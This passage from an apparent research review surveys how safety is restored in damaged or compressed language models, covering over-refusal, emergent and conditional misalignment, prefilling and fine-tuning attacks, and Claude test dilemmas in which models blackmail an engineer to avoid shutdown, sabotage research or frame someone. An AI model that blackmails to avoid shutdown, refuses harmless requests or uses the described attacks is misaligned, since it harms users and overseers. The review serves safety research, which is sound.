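Refusal needs less training, and one example was enough in the one-shot repairs of damaged chat models. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, needed more examples. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 100 to 2,000 safe responses to harmful questions hidden in jailbreak prompts. With 1,000 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was much lower than with 100, over-refusal was slightly higher,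 and maths and coding ability held steady. The researchers concluded that about 1,000 examples were enough, though they compared different amounts only on this model.

### Why more refusals can make a model worse

More task data can also do harm. In He and colleagues' PASER experiments, retraining a pruned Llama 2 on all of Alpaca lowered its reasoning scores. Safety data carries the more specific risk that, if every alarming prompt in it ends in a refusal, the model can fit the data by refusing anything that sounds alarming. Adding more refusals strengthens this shortcut, since the data has no examples of alarming prompts that get an answer. Maths data is less prone to the problem because a bad shortcut, such as always adding the numbers in a question, soon gives wrong answers.

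Harmless examples with alarming wording contradict the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning-model study normally added 100 such examples to 1,000 safety examples. The next table compares the 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without them, across three ways of writing the reasoning.

| Training data | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 safety examples | 1.3–2.0% | Up to 54.7% |
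| 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones | 4.0–7.3% | 6.7–12.0% |

The harmless examples prevented most of the over-refusal, while ASR rose by only a few points. But the 100 examples and the 150 test prompts both came from XSTest, so the examples may prevent less over-refusal on other harmless requests.

A Brazilian Portuguese model shows how the same problem can appear by accident. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe the safety training of a model with 1.7 billion parameters that had hardly ever refused harmful requests. Their training mix had three parts: refusals (R), helpful answers to harmless requests (H), and general instructions (G). The general share is

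$$g=\frac{G}{R+H+G}$$

The researchers increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusals, but kept the general data at 200 examples. The set also included 145 helpful answers, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6% (200 of 1,884). Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. To keep the general share at 49%, they would have needed about 1,620 general examples.

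They corrected this in two further versions. The table gives the results as counts because the tests were so small.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| 3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| 4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

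Versions 2 and 3 both used 1,539 refusals but different amounts of general data, so that number of refusals was not too high in itself. Version 3 still refused some requests it should have answered, such as how to help a friend in crisis. For version 4, the researchers added more helpful answers and repeated the best crisis examples.

Menezes and colleagues then kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the general data from 10% to 60% of the mix. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 8.8% with 40% and 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful requests at shares up to 30%, and 14 or 15 of them at higher shares.

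The researchers recommend a general share of about 40%, but the exact optimum is uncertain because the rise in over-refusal between 50% and 60% is only two prompts, and they trained only one model at each share. The large fall in over-refusal between 10% and 50% is more convincing. Version 4, which has a general share of 48.3%, also did well on a larger test, refusing 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

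### What makes a safety answer correct?

For many tasks, a program can check the training answers. Dhoka and colleagues kept a maths answer in their healing data only if its final number was right, and a function call only if it named a known function. They describe no similar check for refusals. Whether a refusal is correct depends on what the user wants, and two correct refusals can teach a model different things.

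Kim and Kim (2026) studied this second problem in *Refuse without Refusal*. They divided safety answers into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale, which explains why the request is harmful. They then rewrote the same answers in three forms: the statement alone, the rationale alone, and the statement followed by the rationale.

They trained four base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 Alpaca instructions and 256 of these examples. After training on statements with rationales, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on rationales alone explained how to blow up the balloon, but it warned against blowing up a house and didn't explain how.

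The researchers also repeated the training with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows how often Llama refused XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 65% | 30% |

On Llama, extra statements made over-refusal much worse, while extra rationales made almost no difference. On the other three models, extra rationales did increase over-refusal. Going from 256 to 2,048 examples in rationale-only training raised it by 7 points on Mistral, 8 on Gemma and 11 on Qwen. On Qwen, statement-only training also raised it by 11 points. Over-refusal was still always lower with rationales than with statements.

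The changing mix of training data may partly explain that drawback. If the number of Alpaca instructions stayed at 1,024, their share fell from 80% to 33%, much as the share of general data fell for the Portuguese model.

Several control experiments help explain why statements have this effect:

- Shortening each rationale to one sentence left Llama's over-refusal at 26%, so the length of the answer is not the cause.
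- Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale raised over-refusal from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing.
- Using 15 different refusal statements instead of the original ones lowered over-refusal from 61% to 45%.
- Moving the statement to the end of the answer lowered it from 61% to 40%.

A repeated opening therefore seems to cause much of the damage. A model can learn to produce the same first words whenever a prompt contains certain cues, and the rest of the answer follows from them. To test this, Kim and Kim added refusal statements only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. Its answers to harmless questions containing "steal" did not change. The result for "money" was less clear, because Llama answered fewer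 harmless questions containing it whichever word the researchers chose.

Over-refusal was lower when rationales named the requested action. It was 20% with rationales such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" and 34% with ones that referred only to "this kind of behavior". Meta's chat version of the model refused 15% of the same prompts.

Training on rationales alone made Llama slightly less safe in one test. With 256 examples, it complied with 6% of the harmful requests, compared with 2% when trained on statements alone or on statements and rationales together. On four tests that included disguised requests, it complied with 20% on average, about the same as with statements and rationales together (21%) and less than with statements alone (25%).

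The results come from models learning to refuse for the first time, so they don't show that rationales would repair a damaged chat model as quickly as ordinary refusals would. A search for refusal phrases could also count a rationale that contains none as harmful. Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge instead.

For reasoning models, a response with a safe final answer can still be a bad training example. In their reasoning-model study, Zhang and colleagues first trained the 7-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's own safe responses, which lowered ASR only from 63.3% to 38.0%. In many of these responses, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its harmless framing, such as whether to play the character that a jailbreak prompt asked for. The safety filter did not catch this hesitation. In a comparison with 250 examples per version, removing all the other risky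 patterns from the reasoning didn't help, but removing the hesitation as well cut ASR from 45.0% to 21.0%.

When the researchers instead prompted DeepSeek-R1 to recognise the risk and refuse without considering alternatives, training on the new responses lowered average ASR to 6.7%. A fixed refusal with no reasoning was much less reliable, leaving the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR at 63.3%. On Qwen3 14B, it lowered ASR to 1.3% but cut the score on a coding test from 63.9% to 25.9%.

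A model can also score well in safety training and still fail to refuse new harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues tried three times to make their Portuguese models safer with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) before they turned to supervised training on refusals. In one DPO run, the model learned to rank the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

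This is possible because DPO rewards a relative change. Suppose the probability of a refusal's opening rises from 0.001 to 0.02, while that of a compliant opening falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The ratio of the first to the second has increased 40-fold, but the model will still usually comply. DPO worked better in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, perhaps because those chat models already tended to refuse and DPO could strengthen that tendency.

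### Does a maths model need maths calibration data?

For task data, matching the domain is less dependable than might be expected. None of the five general text sources that Williams and Aletras tested was consistently the best. With SparseGPT on LLaMA 7B, Wikipedia gave the best perplexity on Wikipedia text but the lowest average score on other tasks. Chance also affected the results, with ten samples from a single source producing accuracies between 52.7% and 61.7% on one small reasoning test.

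Salim and colleagues compared general and matched data more directly. For each layer of gpt-oss-20b, their method looks for the set of experts that best reproduces the layer's original output on the calibration text, then deletes the rest. They calibrated with C4 (general web text), competition maths problems, or a private collection of varied Chinese text.

| Calibration data | Maths questions (MathQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average |
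|---|---|---|---|
| None, unpruned model | 36.5% | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Maths problems | 40.8% | 58.5% | 49.7% |
| C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% | 50.3% |
| Private varied text | 40.5% | 61.1% | 50.8% |

The maths data was slightly better for maths and C4 was better for general knowledge, which put C4 marginally ahead on average. All three pruned models beat the original, so the scores probably depend on more than how much knowledge each model kept. Differences of one or two points are therefore weak evidence that either kind of data is better.

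With moderate pruning, calibrating on English text worked about as well as calibrating on text in the matching language, across seven languages. When pruning removed more experts, performance in the other languages fell faster with English calibration than with matching text.

Other studies disagree about how much it helps to match calibration data to the task. In *Frequency Matters* (2026), a model with a quarter of its weights pruned scored 76.6% on school maths after calibration on general text and 75.7% after calibration on maths. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* reports that calibrating on code instead of C4 raised a coding score by 60%. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that a model calibrated on maths kept its full score on school maths after losing half of its experts.

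*Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on the test. The researchers removed 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and varied only the calibration data.

| Calibration data | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (Math-Hard) | Code (HumanEval) | Code (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 89.8% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 52.4% |
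| Maths | 89.6% | 56.0% | 72.0% | 26.4% |
| Code | 89.1% | 55.7% | 66.5% | 51.6% |

The choice of data made no real difference on school maths, but using C4 nearly halved the score on harder maths. Maths data gave the best result on one coding test and the worst on the other. The subject of the data alone therefore doesn't reliably predict which skills pruning will preserve. Pruning with general text may preserve common skills but remove experts that only harder or more specialised problems use. A developer should test the skill that matters, because data on the same subject may not protect it.

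### Selecting safety data for breadth

For safety, useful general data covers many kinds of harm. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to get this coverage with few examples in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. (They are not the team that restored pruned weights.) Their dataset, Less is Safer, contains 1,200 harmful prompts with safe answers and 1,200 harmless prompts that sound risky.

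They find interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona". To pick out the features related to safety, they compare how often each one is active in safety prompts and in ordinary Alpaca prompts:

$$\text{Score}(j)=\log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}}-\log\frac{p_j^{\text{general}}}{1-p_j^{\text{general}}}$$

Here p is the share of prompts in which feature j is active. The paper also adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.2% of ordinary ones scores 2.3. A feature active in 50% of safety prompts and 40% of ordinary ones scores only 0.4, even though the gap in percentage points is larger. The score keeps rare but distinctive features, such as one for biological weapons, from looking unimportant.

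The method then picks prompts one at a time, choosing whichever adds the most new safety features per word. It divides by length because long prompts activate more features of every kind. A 17-word question about hiding corporate fraud ranked eighth, while a 212-word request that repeated the same violent theme ranked 18,773rd.

For the harmless half, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash keeps rewriting a prompt to sound riskier until a separate safety model flags it. Gemini also checks that the request is still harmless and writes a helpful answer. A human reviewer judged 91% of a sample of 200 suitable.

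Selecting prompts by features helped when data was scarce. The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, then trained it on 1,200 harmful prompts selected this way from a public dataset. The model gave unsafe answers 8.9% of the time, averaged over six sets of harmful requests, compared with 13.1% when it was trained on 1,200 randomly chosen prompts.

The next table shows larger training sets for the same model. WildJailbreak includes examples aimed at over-refusal, but TRIDENT-Edge, the source of the new dataset's harmful prompts, does not.

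| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Its harmful kind only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Its harmless kind only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

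Over-refusal depends on more than the amount of data. Increasing the TRIDENT-Edge data about eightfold from 2,400 examples hardly changed either measure. Using all of WildJailbreak improved both measures, probably because it added harmless examples as well as harmful ones.

The new dataset's better balance comes mainly from its harmless half, not from how the researchers selected the harmful prompts. At 2,400 examples, the selected harmful prompts did almost no better on safety than random ones from TRIDENT-Edge and caused slightly more over-refusal. Pham and colleagues likewise found that careful selection helped most with small sets. A developer who already has a few thousand varied refusals would probably gain more from adding harmless requests that sound risky than from choosing the refusals more carefully.

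## Does recovered safety hold outside the test?

A repaired model may pass a safety test even if its behaviour has changed only on prompts like those in the test. Several recent studies checked for this by testing repaired models on other kinds of prompts, and part of the old misbehaviour often came back.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three greatly reduced misaligned answers to the usual test questions, often to almost none. But the models still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the bad training data, a pattern the researchers call conditional misalignment.

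To test dilution, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions 100 times each, with and without a cue, an instruction to answer in a code-like format.

| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Cue, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
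| Cue, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% barely lowered the rate of misbehaviour when the cue was present. Dilution mostly limited where the misbehaviour appeared.

Cues from other subjects also brought out misaligned answers, though less often. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they moved three of the questions to a seafood or maritime setting, 1.4–8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

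Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it with the bad data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the cue was present, about ten times the rate without it, but only about ten answers in 2,400 across three training runs. The result also suggests that timing matters, because the later training used fewer than two good examples for every bad one, compared with four in the 20% mix.

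When the cue was present, misalignment fell with more later training. A repair with about 120 examples, like Wang and colleagues', may therefore leave more of this misalignment than the repair with 10,000 did, even if both look nearly complete on standard questions.

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the bad examples during fine-tuning that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. They want the model to link the behaviour to the instruction instead of adopting it generally.

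That link can turn the instruction into a cue for the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography into 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the resulting models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90 examples. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought the persona back in some models. With a different inoculation instruction, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back, so it is hard to predict which prompts will act as cues. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that negating the cue often failed to stop the misbehaviour.

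Two changes to the training data weakened the effect in some models. In a separate test with false trivia answers, restoring the inoculation instruction made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training answers lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

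### Breaking the link between context and behaviour

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains conditional misalignment as a false association. If a model trains on bad security advice and general safety examples, every security prompt it sees has a bad answer. The safety examples never mention security, so nothing in the data teaches the model to behave well when a user mentions it.

Their remedy is to copy half of the safety examples and add a sentence from the fine-tuning data to each copy, keeping the safe answer the same. For example, a user might mention security alerts on a laptop before asking an unrelated question. This needs no labels and no knowledge of which domain is affected.

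Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on 5,400 examples of bad advice mixed with 1,080 safety examples. Each test prompt was one sentence about the user's situation followed by an unrelated question. In the last three rows of the table, the copies replace half of the general examples, so the total number of examples stays the same.

| Safety data | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
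| Half exact copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half copies with an everyday sentence | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half copies with a sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without a cue, general safety data had already lowered misalignment to 1.9–5.6%, so a standard test would have missed most of the remaining problem.

The results also help separate the effect of format from the effect of topic. Everyday sentences gave the safety examples the right format, a situation followed by a request, and this alone produced 73–83% of the improvement over exact copies. Sentences from the damaged domain produced the rest.

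The remedy doesn't repair the damaged domain, where the models still gave misaligned answers to 93–99% of new requests for advice. Mai and Kaczér intended this, because a company that offers fine-tuning may not know whether a customer's data is bad. But a developer who wants to repair the model would also need good answers in that domain. The study covers one model, and the test cues came from the same domains as the added sentences.

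### Forty examples and the length of an answer

A surface difference between good and bad data can also make a repair look stronger than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. The dataset had 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer.

Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the repaired model again.

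The paper calls emergent misalignment and its repair brittle because the result depended so much on answer length, a superficial property. It is less clear whether 40 examples are still enough once the lengths match, because the abstract reports that the rapid recovery largely disappeared, while a figure caption describes recovery soon after the correction. Forty long answers contain more training text than 40 short ones, so studies of small safety sets should report the number of tokens as well as the number of examples.

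The finding may not apply to refusal. The researchers also ran StrongREJECT, a test that uses harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment in the results.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%.

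The probability of a harmful response h to a request x shows why this can be a weakness:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can make the response very unlikely by lowering only the first probability. If something other than the model supplies the opening, the model may continue much as it would have before safety training.

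Prefilling attacks start the answer for the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. Fine-tuning can also make a model produce harmful content. Six updates on harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens of the answer changed most.

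Besides the low-rank account, shallow alignment may help explain why small repairs work. One refusal example might repair so much because it only has to restore a familiar opening to the model's responses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly describes refusal as partly a shallow mechanism at the model's output, which makes it easy to lose and regain.

To teach Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained it on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time, the training response was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. They also trained the model on harmless instructions with its original answers to preserve its other behaviour.

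The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. An attack that adds an optimised string to the request still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model also kept slightly more of its safety after ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it.

The researchers also tried to protect the opening tokens during later fine-tuning. Their method multiplies each token's usual gradient by

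$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If training has made a token 2.7 times as likely as it was originally, w is about 0.24 when β is 2, so the token has little further influence. When β is 0.1, w is about 0.95.

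After Llama 2 was trained on dialogue summaries, its attack success rate was 3.2% with this method and 23.4% without it, while its summary score was only slightly lower with the method. The drop was larger for school maths, where accuracy was 37.4% with the method and 41.7% without it.

### Repairing more than the opening

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, try to restore safety throughout the response after fine-tuning. They look for tokens that the base model still favours more than the chat model does during a harmful answer. Many of these are punctuation, formatting or common words, so the method targets more than harmful terms.

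The repair has two parts. One trains the model to imitate a teacher whose token scores, z, exaggerate the difference between the chat and base models:

$$z_{\text{teacher}}=1.2\,z_{\text{chat}}-0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

The teacher gives a token 3.4 if it scores 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and 0.6 if those scores are reversed. The other part penalises high scores for the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the chat model. The researchers found these tokens using 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, and used school maths problems for the imitation.

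They tested the method on three chat models whose safety had declined after fine-tuning on Dolly. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that the models answered harmfully. (The paper calls this the "harmfulness rejection rate", but lower is better.)

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
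| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.3% |

The repaired models also kept most of what they had learned from Dolly. Their maths scores are weaker evidence that other abilities survived, because the repair included training on maths problems. The researchers did not measure over-refusal.

Prefilling attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time after repair, compared with 47.4% for the original model and 69.3–73.4% for three methods that try to preserve safety during fine-tuning. The repair therefore restored about as much resistance to these attacks as the model had before, which was not much. The original model's rate nearly matches the paper's figure for Llama 3.1 with four prefilled tokens. With longer prefills, the undamaged Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 90.1% of the time.

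### Training on advice instead of the test

Training on safety data that closely matches a test can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers found this when they tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model working on its own could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

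| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last dataset, the user faces the ethical problem and the model only gives advice. This dataset is much less like the test, but it worked as well as a closely matched dataset about 28 times its size. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit, where training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on similar dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it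 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

This is the best evidence in the literature against matching safety data closely to the failure, but the two datasets differ in more than their domain. Claude had reviewed and rewritten the advice answers to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, training on the advice data gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%. The answers to the similar dilemmas were not rewritten this way, but training on them still gave a rate of about 3% when they included reasoning about values. Careful answers may therefore explain much of the advice data's advantage, and the experiment doesn't show how well equally careful answers to the similar dilemmas would have worked.

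In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although these texts did not describe the test scenarios either. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical safety training could lead two models to adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on first. The same repair data might therefore work differently on models with different training histories.

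The format of the training data still mattered. Claude's earlier safety training was mostly chat without tools, while the dilemmas required tool use. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations made misbehaviour fall faster, even though the model never needed the tools in those conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues were filling a gap in the safety training of large commercial models, not repairing damage from fine-tuning or compression. Even their smallest effective dataset had 3 million tokens. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, acknowledges that the company's audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations.

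### What a recovery test needs

A sound test needs at least two kinds of prompt tied to the original domain. Ordinary requests in that domain show whether the narrow misbehaviour remains. Unrelated questions with a cue from the damaging data show whether broad misbehaviour returns in that context. A developer who knows the damaging data can take cues from it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts whose internal activations were closest to the inoculation context brought back the most suppressed behaviour, which suggests a way to choose among these cues. If the damaging data is unknown, the developer can only test a wide range of contexts.

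A test also needs enough answers to detect rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of answers, 100 independent answers have about a 66% chance of containing no failure. Even 800 answers without a failure only rule out failure rates above roughly 0.4% with 95% confidence. Repeated answers to the same question provide less evidence than answers to different questions.

The developer also needs to test on unrelated prompts without a cue. These should come from a different source than the repair data, and the developer should keep some of them out of all training decisions. The developer should also report results separately for each kind of harm. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the size and direction of the change in misalignment varied between models and categories. In Qwen3 14B, for example, the average increase was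 relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. For refusal, some tests should start the model's response with the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

The harmless prompts in a test should include both ordinary tasks and requests that only sound alarming. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that refused every harmful test prompt but also refused 15.6% of safe prompts, up from 2.8%.

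Finally, the developer should fine-tune the repaired model again on ordinary data and repeat all the tests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a theory that predicts some loss of safety. According to the theory, further training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour because the model learned from far more pretraining data than safety data. Bach and colleagues' results show that even a strengthened model can become less safe. They applied their method to an undamaged Llama 3.1 and then fine-tuned it on Dolly. The model then answered 12.3% of harmful requests, about half the rate without the method.

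The original model should go through the same extra fine-tuning, since it may lose safety too. The next table gives invented results for two repairs.

| Measure | Original | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, standard test | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests answered, damaged domain | 4% | 5% | 30% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8% | 9% | 35% |
| Harmful requests answered after more ordinary fine-tuning | 12% | 14% | 60% |

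The two repairs look the same on the standard test. Repair A brings the model close to its original behaviour, including its weakness to fine-tuning. After Repair B, the model still fails in the damaged domain, refuses too many harmless requests and loses most of its apparent safety in the next round of training.
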